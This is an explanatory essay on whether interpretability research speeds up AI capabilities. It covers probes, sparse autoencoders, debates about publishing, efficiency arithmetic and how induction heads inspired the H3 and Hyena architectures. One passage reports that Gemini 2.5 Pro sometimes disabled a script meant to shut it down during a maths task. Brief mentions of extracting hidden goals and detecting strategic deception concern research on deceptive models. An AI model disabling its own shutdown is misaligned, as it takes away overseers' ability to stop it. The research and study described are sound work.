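# Can interpretability speed up AI progress? The arguments, the evidence so far, and how researchers judge it

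## What interpretability is, and what would count as a speedup or as traction

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internals, the numbers it computes between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the computations themselves, much as an engineer might take apart a compiled program to recover its source code. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Many of them hope that understanding networks will make AI safer. It might also make AI more capable sooner. Checking these claims about speed requires some vocabulary and an idea of what the evidence would look like.

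### From text to activations

A language model such as Claude or GPT is a transformer, a type of neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, usually thousands long. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the list for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. Each part adds its results to the lists. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. To write a paragraph, it picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs again.

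*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean a hidden unit of an MLP layer, as is usual in work on language models. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function that sets negative values to zero. The result is the neuron's activation. More loosely, an activation is any number that part of the network produces while processing an input. Activations change with every token, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

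A language model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them automatically. The training software gives the model a stretch of text and measures how much probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is a single number for how poor those predictions were. Calculus gives the direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and the software nudges all the weights that way. After trillions of tokens, the model can write working code, but no document states how it does so. Engineers wrote the architecture and the training rule, but the methods the model uses to add two numbers or keep track of who is speaking in a dialogue are in the weights, unlabeled. The blog Astral Codex Ten uses the field's stock phrase for this, "grown, not built", and puts a modern model at millions of neurons and trillions of connections. A developer can look up the value of any weight,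 but it is hard to work out what the weights mean.

### Concepts as directions

Researchers who tried to label a network's neurons one at a time kept finding neurons that seemed to have several unrelated functions, which they called polysemantic. The most famous, Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, makes the general point that the concepts a network computes with need not correspond to single neurons. Much of the field therefore turned to a different unit, the feature. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations.

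In a toy example with three neurons from Astral Codex Ten, a researcher gives the model many texts about cats and averages the activations to get [0.8, 0, 0.35]. If each neuron is an axis, that list is an arrow from the origin, and the arrow may be the "cat" direction. A probe is a simple classifier that tests for this direction. The most basic kind multiplies each new activation by the matching number in the arrow and adds up the products. If a text about a kitten produces [0.7, 0.1, 0.4], its score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.70. A text about income tax that produces [0.1, 0.9, 0.1] scores only 0.115. With a cutoff of 0.4, the probe classifies both texts correctly.

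Suppose that a text about chairs produces [0.8, 0.6, 0]. It scores 0.64, so the probe wrongly detects a cat, because the first neuron takes part in both concepts. Adding chair texts to the training examples would fix this, because the probe could learn a negative weight for the second neuron. A weight of −0.6 would lower the chair's score to 0.28 and leave the kitten's at 0.64. But the probe's reliability depends on its examples, and somebody has to think of including chairs. Even a reliable probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

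Steering can supply some of that missing evidence. It changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. Adding the cat arrow to the income-tax text's activations gives [0.9, 0.9, 0.45], which scores about 0.88. The later layers then receive activations that partly resemble those of a text about cats. If the model's output shifts towards cats, the direction has a causal role.

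The chair trouble is a small case of a larger one. In three dimensions only three arrows can stand at right angles to one another, so a fourth concept has to overlap with the others. In thousands of dimensions there is room for a vast number of arrows that are nearly at right angles, and since only a few concepts matter for any one token, the overlaps rarely do much harm. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks exploit this, and store more features than they have neurons. (Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the early evidence for it, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, has tested part of that argument on 23 models.)

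If superposition holds, someone has to undo the overlap. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a very large set. Call the activations x. In the basic version the SAE computes a much longer list f = ReLU(Ax + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then rebuilds the original as x̂ = Bf + c. Training lowers

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

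The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises having many features active at once. Each column of B is a candidate direction, and a person or another model names it by looking at the texts on which it activates. One early SAE split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Researchers did not have to name these concepts in advance, as they would for a probe.

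A circuit is a set of connected parts, such as features or neurons, that together carry out an identifiable computation. A well-known circuit, found in a small model in 2022, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Leo Gao of OpenAI points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that this circuit includes more than two dozen attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) and that the researchers did not try to explain the MLPs. His team's newer circuits cover behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, but in models the team trained from scratch to be easier to interpret.

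### How much understanding is enough

Researchers disagree about how completely interpretability should explain a network. The ambitious goal is full reverse-engineering, which would leave nothing important in the network's behaviour unexplained. Gao defends this goal by comparing it to debugging software. A programmer who debugs by printing out a few values learns little from each experiment and can stay wrong for a long time, whereas a proper debugger exposes the bad assumptions all at once. He also expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones, and thinks a safety method is more likely to carry over to them if people know why it works.

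The other goal is partial understanding, enough to predict, catch or change one behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had switched to this goal, partly out of disappointment with the ambitious one. According to Wiblin, Neel Nanda, a founding figure of the field who works there, thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead. Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Its *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift from fully understanding mechanisms towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

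A commenter on Gao's essay questioned what "full" understanding could mean. If it means that someone can answer any question about the model, it looks unattainable, because models learn more detail about the world than any human can hold. Looking up only the relevant detail wouldn't be enough, since a perfect answer also requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. If the aim is only to get answers that are much more robust than the alternatives, the commenter saw little reason to keep calling it ambitious. Gao grants that full understanding may be impossible, but he would take the bet anyway because the potential benefit is so large.

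### Three questions about speed

The question of whether interpretability is speeding things up can be about capabilities, safety work or interpretability itself. For capabilities, the question is whether findings about model internals help developers build stronger models sooner, for example by suggesting a better architecture or helping them diagnose a training fault in days instead of months. For safety work, it is whether auditors find dangerous behaviour, trace its cause and fix it faster with interpretability tools than without them. For interpretability itself, it is whether explaining a given behaviour takes less time and labour than it did a few years ago.

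A yes to one of these does not imply a yes to the others. AI agents could run interpretability experiments a hundred times faster and still find nothing that a developer or an auditor wants. A crude tool can nonetheless make an audit succeed. According to Google DeepMind, the best method for one problem in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a steering direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Capability and safety are harder to separate, because the same diagnosis can help with both. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists capability gains among the risks of the work, alongside benefits for understanding, control and alignment. A capability gain that results from work meant for safety is usually called a capability externality.

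Any claim of a speedup also requires an estimate of how long the advance would have taken without interpretability, because only the actual time is on record. For example, if an advance took three years with interpretability and would have taken four without it, interpretability saved a year.

### Yardsticks for traction

Traction means evidence that work on a problem is yielding results that people can check. A field can have traction long before it speeds up anything else.

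One measure is the share of a network that an explanation covers. Researchers replace part of the network's output with what the explanation predicts, and see how much of the model's performance remains. On a common scale, 100% is the loss of the intact model and zero is the loss when the part's output is replaced with its average. If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 4.0 with the average and 3.25 with the explanation's predictions, the explanation recovers 75%. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate, a defender of the field cites an explanation of a single attention head in GPT-2 Small that recovered 77%, while a more specific version recovered 30–40%.

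The sceptic in that debate was unimpressed because basic syntax earns much of the score on this measure, so even GPT-2 Small gets most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation could therefore cover 90% of a model's performance and miss everything that makes the model capable or dangerous. The sceptic wanted something like 99%. The defender replied that the safety-relevant gap between two models probably comes from a few crucial places, so an overall percentage may be the wrong standard. Gao reports that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones.

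A different test is whether interpretability beats simpler methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging an explanation by, among other tests, whether it competes with such baselines and whether it lets people do something otherwise hard or impossible. Many baselines are black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs; white-box methods also use its internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from the DeepMind team, describes a case where a black-box method was enough. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a series of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it, and rewrote the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority. The model always complied after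 that, and the researchers investigated no further.

Contests like this favour problems that someone has already spotted, so they can undervalue a tool whose main use is finding things nobody thought to look for. They can also lead people to dismiss a young method too early. For that reason, the sceptic in the debate accepted some "industrial policy", meaning support for work that cannot compete yet.

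Use in a real model release is harder to fake than a laboratory demonstration, because the tool has to work on a frontier model before a deadline. Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card, and Astral Codex Ten reports that probes and SAEs were used in the tests described in the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A mention in a system card does not show that the tool changed the release decision or found anything a simpler test would have missed.

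Counterfactual contribution is the part of an advance that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the work in question. Dates, the designers' own accounts, and any sign that other groups reached the same design by trial and error all help in estimating it. This criterion comes closest to measuring a speedup, but it misses diffuse influence. For example, an engineer may design differently because of an idea they absorbed about how attention works, without citing anyone.

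The last yardstick, for projects that don't have results yet, is whether the work is well scoped and the researchers will soon find out if they are wrong. Google DeepMind recommends choosing a proxy task, an objective, measurable task where success would show progress toward the larger goal. In one example, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others, who don't know the goal, try to extract it. For open-ended exploration, the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working.

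Quick feedback can also mislead. The team warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would score very well on its benchmark but fail on real strategic deception. A commenter on the post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, let alone have worked only on plans likely to produce results within ten years. The team acknowledges that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs. It still wants more pragmatic work at the margin because it expects researchers to do too much curiosity-driven work, which many of them find most appealing.

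## The argument that understanding networks will speed up building them

The argument that interpretability will speed up capabilities has four premises. The first is that better tools help developers understand how networks work. The second is that developers can use that understanding to find where their models are inefficient. The third is that they can then make improvements faster than they would by trial and error. The fourth is that this improves capabilities at least as much as safety. Many people accept the first two premises and dispute the others.

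An early version of the argument appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger's account of the thinking of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate. In his view, machine-learning researchers mostly tried techniques on benchmarks and kept whatever raised the score. He wanted them to design models deliberately, using an understanding of why a model behaves as it does to improve it. He suggested that someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge. Hubinger wrote that this approach would probably speed up capabilities.

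Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain (2023) state the argument's premise in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*: the better people understand a model, the easier it is to improve. Companies now promote the same idea. Eric Ho of Goodfire, a startup that builds interpretability tools, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that interpretability should be core infrastructure for AI development. Ho has a commercial interest in this claim and made it on an investor's website, so it shows what Goodfire hopes to deliver and little else.

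### How good the tools have to be

In 2023 the usual explanation for why interpretability had not produced capability gains was that its tools were bad. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, 2023) collected opinions from several researchers. One, listed only as Lucius, wrote that the field had barely begun to understand networks. Lucius's bar for real understanding was the ability to write a language model about as good as GPT-2 by hand in C, with no training. At that point Lucius expected a high risk of massive capability gains, because people had found current architectures mostly by guesswork and those designs were probably nowhere near the limit of what the hardware and data allow. Neel Nanda agreed that interpretability had so far done little for capabilities or for alignment, and gave the same reason.

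This makes the argument hard to test. If weak tools cannot help, years without a capability gain from interpretability are poor evidence about what strong tools would do. But people could make the same excuse for any method that has not worked yet. Cases where partial understanding helped, or should have helped but didn't, are therefore more informative than the overall record.

The tools have improved since. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were multiplying fast, although people in the field still met responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. But explaining a network does not by itself improve it, and the second premise requires improved networks.

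### From a diagnosis to a better model

Olah's best example in 2019 was a modest fix for image-generating networks, which at the time often covered their pictures with a faint checkerboard. Researchers traced the pattern to the layers that enlarge the image, which painted overlapping patches and so covered some pixels more often than others. Resizing the image first and then applying an ordinary layer removed most of the pattern. Olah found it striking that the fix did more to get the models to do what people intended than to improve results on any standard benchmark.

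Hobbhahn and Chan describe three routes by which interpretability could raise capabilities:

- An attempt to make a network more interpretable might also make it more capable. They knew of no case, although one such attempt had cost almost nothing in performance.
- A finding might give somebody else the idea for a better design. They knew of two cases, the architectures H3 and Hyena, both motivated by Anthropic's work on attention heads that continue repeated patterns.
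- Tools might shorten the cycle of ordinary development. A developer who can check directly whether a model has learned a concept needs fewer rounds of retraining and retesting to get it there.

Mckernon and Shovelain offered a much bigger example, DeepMind's Chinchilla result of 2022, which showed how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training data. The result led directly to better models, but DeepMind found it by training hundreds of models of different sizes and comparing their losses, without looking inside any of them. It counts as interpretability only if the term covers almost any careful measurement.

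Chinchilla is a better example for the sceptics. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much less computation language models need than they did in 2012, and attributes 88% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, attributes most of that gain to two changes: the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, and the Chinchilla rebalancing. Neither came from studying what a trained network had learned. The transformer's inventors mainly wanted a design that could process all the positions in a text at once.

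### Trial and error is hard to beat

Even a correct diagnosis saves time only if developers would otherwise have taken longer to find the fix. Olah himself called the existing methods "formidable competitors". One of them is neural architecture search, in which software automatically tries out many designs. He thought interpretability would have to advance a lot before designing networks from principles could compete. This reassured him because he expected safety benefits to arrive well before any acceleration. He said he would be more cautious if interpretability already seemed to be speeding up capabilities.

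A commenter in a 2024 discussion wrote that mechanistic understanding has historically underperformed as a research strategy. When asked why, the commenter cited the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The lesson supports the claim only in part. Sutton had in mind systems such as chess programs into which people wrote their own understanding of the game, and a developer who finds and removes wasted capacity in a layer is not adding knowledge of that kind. The lesson applies more strongly to clever new structures that look good in a small model, since many of them stop helping once the model and its training data grow.

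*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes improving an existing approach, such as by finding better training settings, from discovering a new one. Its author, who disclaims any expertise, guesses that interpretability is badly suited to the first because the cycle of tweaking and retesting is already too fast for current tools to help. The post also records an objection from the forum user habryka that tools for visualising training often do shorten that cycle. The author worries more that interpretability could lead to new approaches. In the post's scenario, an interpretability team publishes a result with implications for performance, and the rest of the field notices and takes up a subject it had treated as an academic curiosity.

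The argument depends heavily on how long experiments take and how much they cost. When a test run takes an afternoon, trying fifty variants is quicker than explaining one. A commenter on another post had doubted that interpretability would help capabilities, but became less sure after hearing that larger models make tinkering slower and more expensive, which might push researchers to look for ideas elsewhere. That seems right to me, but developers can also tinker with small models and hope that the results carry over to larger ones.

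### The rocket analogy

Some people take AI companies' spending on interpretability as a sign that it helps them build better models. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (plex, 2024) compares the field to the US space programme, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. plex wondered how much more enthusiastic the Apollo scientists were because they believed they were working on a great scientific endeavour. On this view, interpretability researchers similarly believe they are doing safety work, while their employers get tools for finding "unhobblings", changes that release abilities a model already has but cannot use well. plex advised them to ask who will cite their work, rather than whether they can think of a story in which it does good.

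Commenters first disputed the history. One pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets rather than the military adapting NASA's. Another added that satellites had many military uses. plex conceded that most of NASA's work had no direct application to war, but doubted that its budget would have been nearly as large without the overlap.

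The more damaging reply came from a commenter who wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities, and that a paper introducing a new technique is weak evidence that the technique is any good. The commenter thought the field was popular for a simpler reason, which is that it offers well-scoped projects and quick feedback, while most alignment research does not. Others said that interpretability teaches skills that lead to well-paid machine-learning jobs, and that companies know how to judge such work when they hire.

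plex asked how the commenter could be sure of hearing about such a contribution. It is a reasonable question, because companies publish little about how they train their best models. Another commenter offered to bet against the claim on different grounds. Olah's writing had shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks, and had probably improved many of their decisions. A good linear algebra textbook works the same way: it is hard to name a model that it improved, but many of the best researchers learned from it.

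The first commenter was not persuaded that the most important intuitions had come from interpretability, and also saw a problem with plex's argument. Companies usually underinvest in benefits that spread thinly across a whole field, because their competitors get them too. If interpretability's influence is spread that thinly, it cannot explain why a company would pay for the research.

A survey could test part of this argument. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, two people discussed asking good machine-learning engineers which ten pieces of writing had helped them most. One offered even odds that none of Olah's interpretability work would make the list, and expected debugging guides and advice on software libraries instead. The other thought the top ten was a high bar and wanted two-to-one odds to take the bet. The survey would measure influence rather than time saved, but the comparison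 to textbooks would be weaker if none of Olah's work appeared.

In a later review of the essay, plex mostly stood by its main claim, that interpretability is not enough to save the world and has strong potential to boost capabilities, but acknowledged the commenters' other explanations for interpretability's popularity. The replies do not refute the claim about potential, but the inference from funding is weaker, because spending shows at most what executives expect to get.

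### Capability or safety first

The last premise is about differential progress, the idea that the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how fast they arrive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in an April 2025 essay, saying that nobody can stop AI but people can change the order in which they build things. On this view, a finding that brings powerful AI six months closer could still be good if it brings the means of controlling AI closer by more than six months.

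Hobbhahn and Chan thought a tool's usefulness for capabilities probably rises in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. A commenter on their post compared neural networks to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into one branch for making bombs and another for making reactors. Some insights might help alignment a bit more than capabilities, or the reverse, but the commenter doubted that anyone could tell which until years after publication. But Stephen Casper, another researcher they consulted, noted that many methods that make networks more interpretable also make them worse at their tasks. A developer who cares only about performance has no reason to adopt such methods.

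A result that saves safety and capabilities researchers the same total amount of work would help safety more in relative terms, because the safety field is much smaller. Suppose that 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, and that a published result saves each group one person-year. The safety field gains 1% of a year's work and the capabilities field 0.01%. One commenter argued from this difference in size that publishing is good for relative progress unless there is a strong argument that interpretability is especially useful for capabilities. The calculation fails if the result saves every capabilities researcher time, as a better architecture would.

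Hubinger gave a different reason for optimism. Interpretability opens up new paths to advanced AI that are easier to make safe. These paths may also be shorter, but he argued that if developers will take the shortest path anyway, it is better for that path to be a safer one. The danger and the benefit also both depend on whether designing models from an understanding of how they work beats automated search. If it does, capabilities accelerate, but the people building the models will have become used to understanding them. If it never does, interpretability doesn't speed up progress, although auditors can still use it.

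The commenter Raemon objected that some understanding could be more dangerous than none, if it is enough to build a very capable system but not enough to make it safe. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, replied that the direct effect of understanding a technology is that people build things that work as intended, and that Raemon's worry requires extra assumptions about which levels of understanding are dangerous and whether the field is above or below them. Hubinger's claim also depends on people continuing to understand what they build. Hobbhahn and Chan, however, expected developers to quickly modify a more interpretable architecture by trial and error and lose some of its interpretability.

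### What to publish

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) supported the field and wanted it to grow, but argued that researchers should be working in private by the time their findings could significantly improve capabilities. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, guessed that interpretability was not yet close to such findings. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter for safety would find serious capability improvements before it solved the safety problem. Ideally, he thought, researchers would form a network across organisations, sharing freely with each other and promising not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. He admitted that secrecy slows research, and thought it much more urgent to make direct capability research private.

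Hobbhahn and Chan proposed deciding case by case whether to publish interpretability research. Publication brings in newcomers, feedback and academic credibility, so they treated it as the default for work with little potential to advance capabilities. They suggested first sharing riskier work in a private document with a few trusted people. It could later go to a safety forum, then a public preprint, then a major conference, if it was shared more widely at all. They considered finding another example of a known type of circuit very low risk, and methods that detect something, such as probes, fairly low risk. They worried most about foundational insights. A breakthrough on superposition, for example, might make transformers much easier to interpret but also cut the computation they need tenfold.

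They also cautioned that nobody can unpublish a result, and that a few findings will account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so a run of harmless publications is weak evidence that a more important one will be harmless.

Nanda thought the choice of research mattered more than publication rules. He wrote that work that would directly cause harm if published is mostly not worth doing, and that he would be sad to see a field in which making models better was high-status. He considered it too hard and too paralysing to track whether somebody might one day build on a basic finding. Casper also preferred to avoid work that is too risky to publish.

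How much secrecy would hold back interpretability depends on how the field progresses. If progress comes as one big insight, a small group can keep it to itself and lose little. A commenter on Soares's post expected it to come as software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things. Early cars and guns improved this way, as did the programming libraries that researchers use to build neural networks. Soares's proposal would give up most of this kind of improvement. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for a world where everyone can easily look inside their models and does.

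### What a gain is worth in time

Neither side in these debates says much about how large the speedup would be. It could be a week or a decade, and some arithmetic helps distinguish between the two.

Researchers measure software progress by how much less computation it takes each year to train a model to a given level of capability. For some time, estimates clustered around a threefold reduction a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: Epoch AI's figure of a halving every eight months, Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and the estimate of about threefold a year in *The Price of Progress* (2025).

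If training efficiency multiplies by r every year, ordinary progress takes ln g / ln r years to improve it by a factor of g. If efficiency triples every year (r = 3), a hypothetical interpretability finding that made training 10% more efficient (g = 1.1) would equal 0.0953 / 1.0986 = 0.087 years of ordinary progress, or about 32 days. A finding that doubled efficiency would equal 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

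A more recent estimate is higher. In his February 2026 essay, which gives his own views and not necessarily Epoch AI's, Anson Ho guessed about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. At that faster pace, each improvement saves less time, with the 10% gain worth 15 days and the doubling 3.6 months.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the figure comes from | One-off 10% gain | One-off doubling |
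|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Anson Ho's range | 50 days | 12 months |
| 3× | Earlier estimates | 32 days | 7.6 months |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess | 15 days | 3.6 months |
| 50× | High end of Anson Ho's range | 9 days | 2.1 months |

Estimates vary widely because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, and because researchers have to assume how computation, capability and time are related. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a different method and reaches a much higher estimate. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives a low estimate, a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the larger figure.

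So the right rate depends on what would have replaced the finding. If a developer could have gained the same 10% from better training data, the tenfold rate applies and the finding saved about two weeks. If the developer would have needed another algorithmic idea, the 1.6-fold rate is closer and the finding saved 74 days. Developers also buy more hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. Combined with tenfold software progress, that growth makes the 10% gain equal to about nine days of progress.

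These are all one-off gains. A developer that doubles its efficiency once gets 3.6 months ahead of where it would have been, and is still 3.6 months ahead five years later. But a tool that speeds up research itself gives a lead that keeps growing.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a research project takes 100 days, including 20 spent working out why a model behaved as it did. If interpretability made this analysis five times faster, the project would take 80 + 4 = 84 days, so research would run 100 / 84, or about 1.19, times as fast. Even instant analysis would only raise that to 1.25, because the other work would still take 80 days.

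*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research in a similar way. It treats research tasks as complements, meaning that more of one cannot fully replace another, so the tasks that nobody has improved become the bottleneck. But it allows some substitution. When analysis becomes faster, researchers can do more of it and run somewhat fewer experiments. Tadepalli sets the degree of substitution at 0.61, where zero means none. At that value, the fivefold improvement makes research about 1.29 times as fast, instead of 1.19, and instant analysis makes it about 1.77 times as fast.

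If software progress keeps pace with research, the 1.19-fold speedup adds 70 days of progress every year. At the tenfold rate, it overtakes the one-off doubling after about 19 months, and after five years the lead is almost a year. The assumption is generous because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli's model includes both effects.

Making one task five times faster and leaving it there also does not produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which each improvement speeds up the next and the rate of progress keeps rising. Tadepalli reserves the term "software intelligence explosion" for that kind of acceleration. It occurs in 49% of his simulations, which concern AI systems that do the research themselves. Even the extra 70 days a year depend on the tool working on each new generation of models. If researchers have to rebuild it every time the architecture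 changes, the time they spend rebuilding it reduces the gain.

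## Induction heads and the architectures they inspired

The usual example of a capability externality starts with the induction head, a small circuit that Anthropic researchers found in toy language models in 2021. By the end of 2022, people trying to replace the transformer's attention layers were testing new designs on the task the circuit performs. This work produced H3 and Hyena, the two architectures that Hobbhahn and Chan listed.

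### How an induction head works

An attention head computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, and copies the values from the positions that match best. An induction head does this to continue repeated patterns. If A B appeared earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

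Take the sequence A B C A. Two heads in different layers share the work:

1. A head in an early layer copies into each position the identity of the token before it. Position 2 now holds "B, preceded by A" and position 3 holds "C, preceded by B".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at position 4 from the current token, A. Its keys come from the "preceded by" information, so the best match is position 2.
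3. The head copies B from position 2 to position 4, and the model gives B a higher probability.

This works for any A and B, even random tokens that never appeared together in training. It takes two attention layers, because the second head uses the first head's output.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads, along with fuzzier versions that match similar tokens, account for most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens better than earlier ones because there is more text to go on. They measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with that at the 50th, and followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short window early in training. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token about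 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at finishing "Dursleys", which keeps recurring, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause. Perhaps the models had just learned to combine layers, which would help with much else besides induction. To test this, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key mixed in the key of the previous token, which lets a single layer perform induction. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The researchers also knocked out individual heads and found that in small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.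 They did not knock out heads in their largest models, and they described the evidence for the general claim as preliminary and indirect.

Later experiments extended the causal evidence somewhat. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence task, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues worked out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that, in a simplified transformer, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

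### H3: a test finds two missing abilities

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million such pairs and a text of 10,000 has about 50 million, so ten times the text costs a hundred times the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size. For each input uᵢ, the layer updates its memory xᵢ and produces an output yᵢ:

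xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

The computation these models need grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. But in 2022 they were clearly worse than transformers at language, and it was unclear whether this was because of their design or because transformers had received more tuning and better hardware support.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two artificial tasks to look for the fault. They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to solve such tasks explains most in-context learning. In the induction task, a special token appears once in a string of random tokens and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a key, "a", and has to output the value paired with it, "2".

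| Two-layer model | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded from the failures that the older models lacked two abilities, remembering the token that came after a particular event and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to supply both:

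H3 = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three projections of the input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose the sequence contains "a 2" and later "a" again. The shift part holds the most recent tokens, so it still has "a" when "2" arrives. The first multiplication lets "2" through because the token before it was "a". The diagonal part then stores "2" for the rest of the sequence, and the second multiplication outputs "2" when "a" appears again. An induction head works in a similar way, but it matches tokens using attention instead of multiplication.

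On ordinary web text, H3 nearly matched the transformer in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, the transformer 20.6, and the two older state space models 24.0 and 24.9. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest beat the transformer with 19.6. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

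### Hyena and the harder tests

H3 still needed those two attention layers to outperform Transformers. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) aimed to remove them. They said they had based their tasks on interpretability research, and they made the tasks harder by using larger vocabularies and much longer sequences. A vocabulary of ten tokens is enough to test whether a design can do recall at all, but larger vocabularies and longer sequences reveal differences between designs that smaller tests miss.

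Hyena alternates long convolutions with gates. A long convolution makes each output a weighted sum of all earlier inputs, with weights that depend only on how far back each input is. A gate then multiplies the result by numbers computed from the current token. H3 is the special case with two rounds and one particular kind of convolution. The team used recall tests to help choose Hyena's convolution. They compared several ways of producing the weights, and a small neural network that generates them from the position did best as sequences and vocabularies grew. At 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% on recall, while H3 scored 0.6%.

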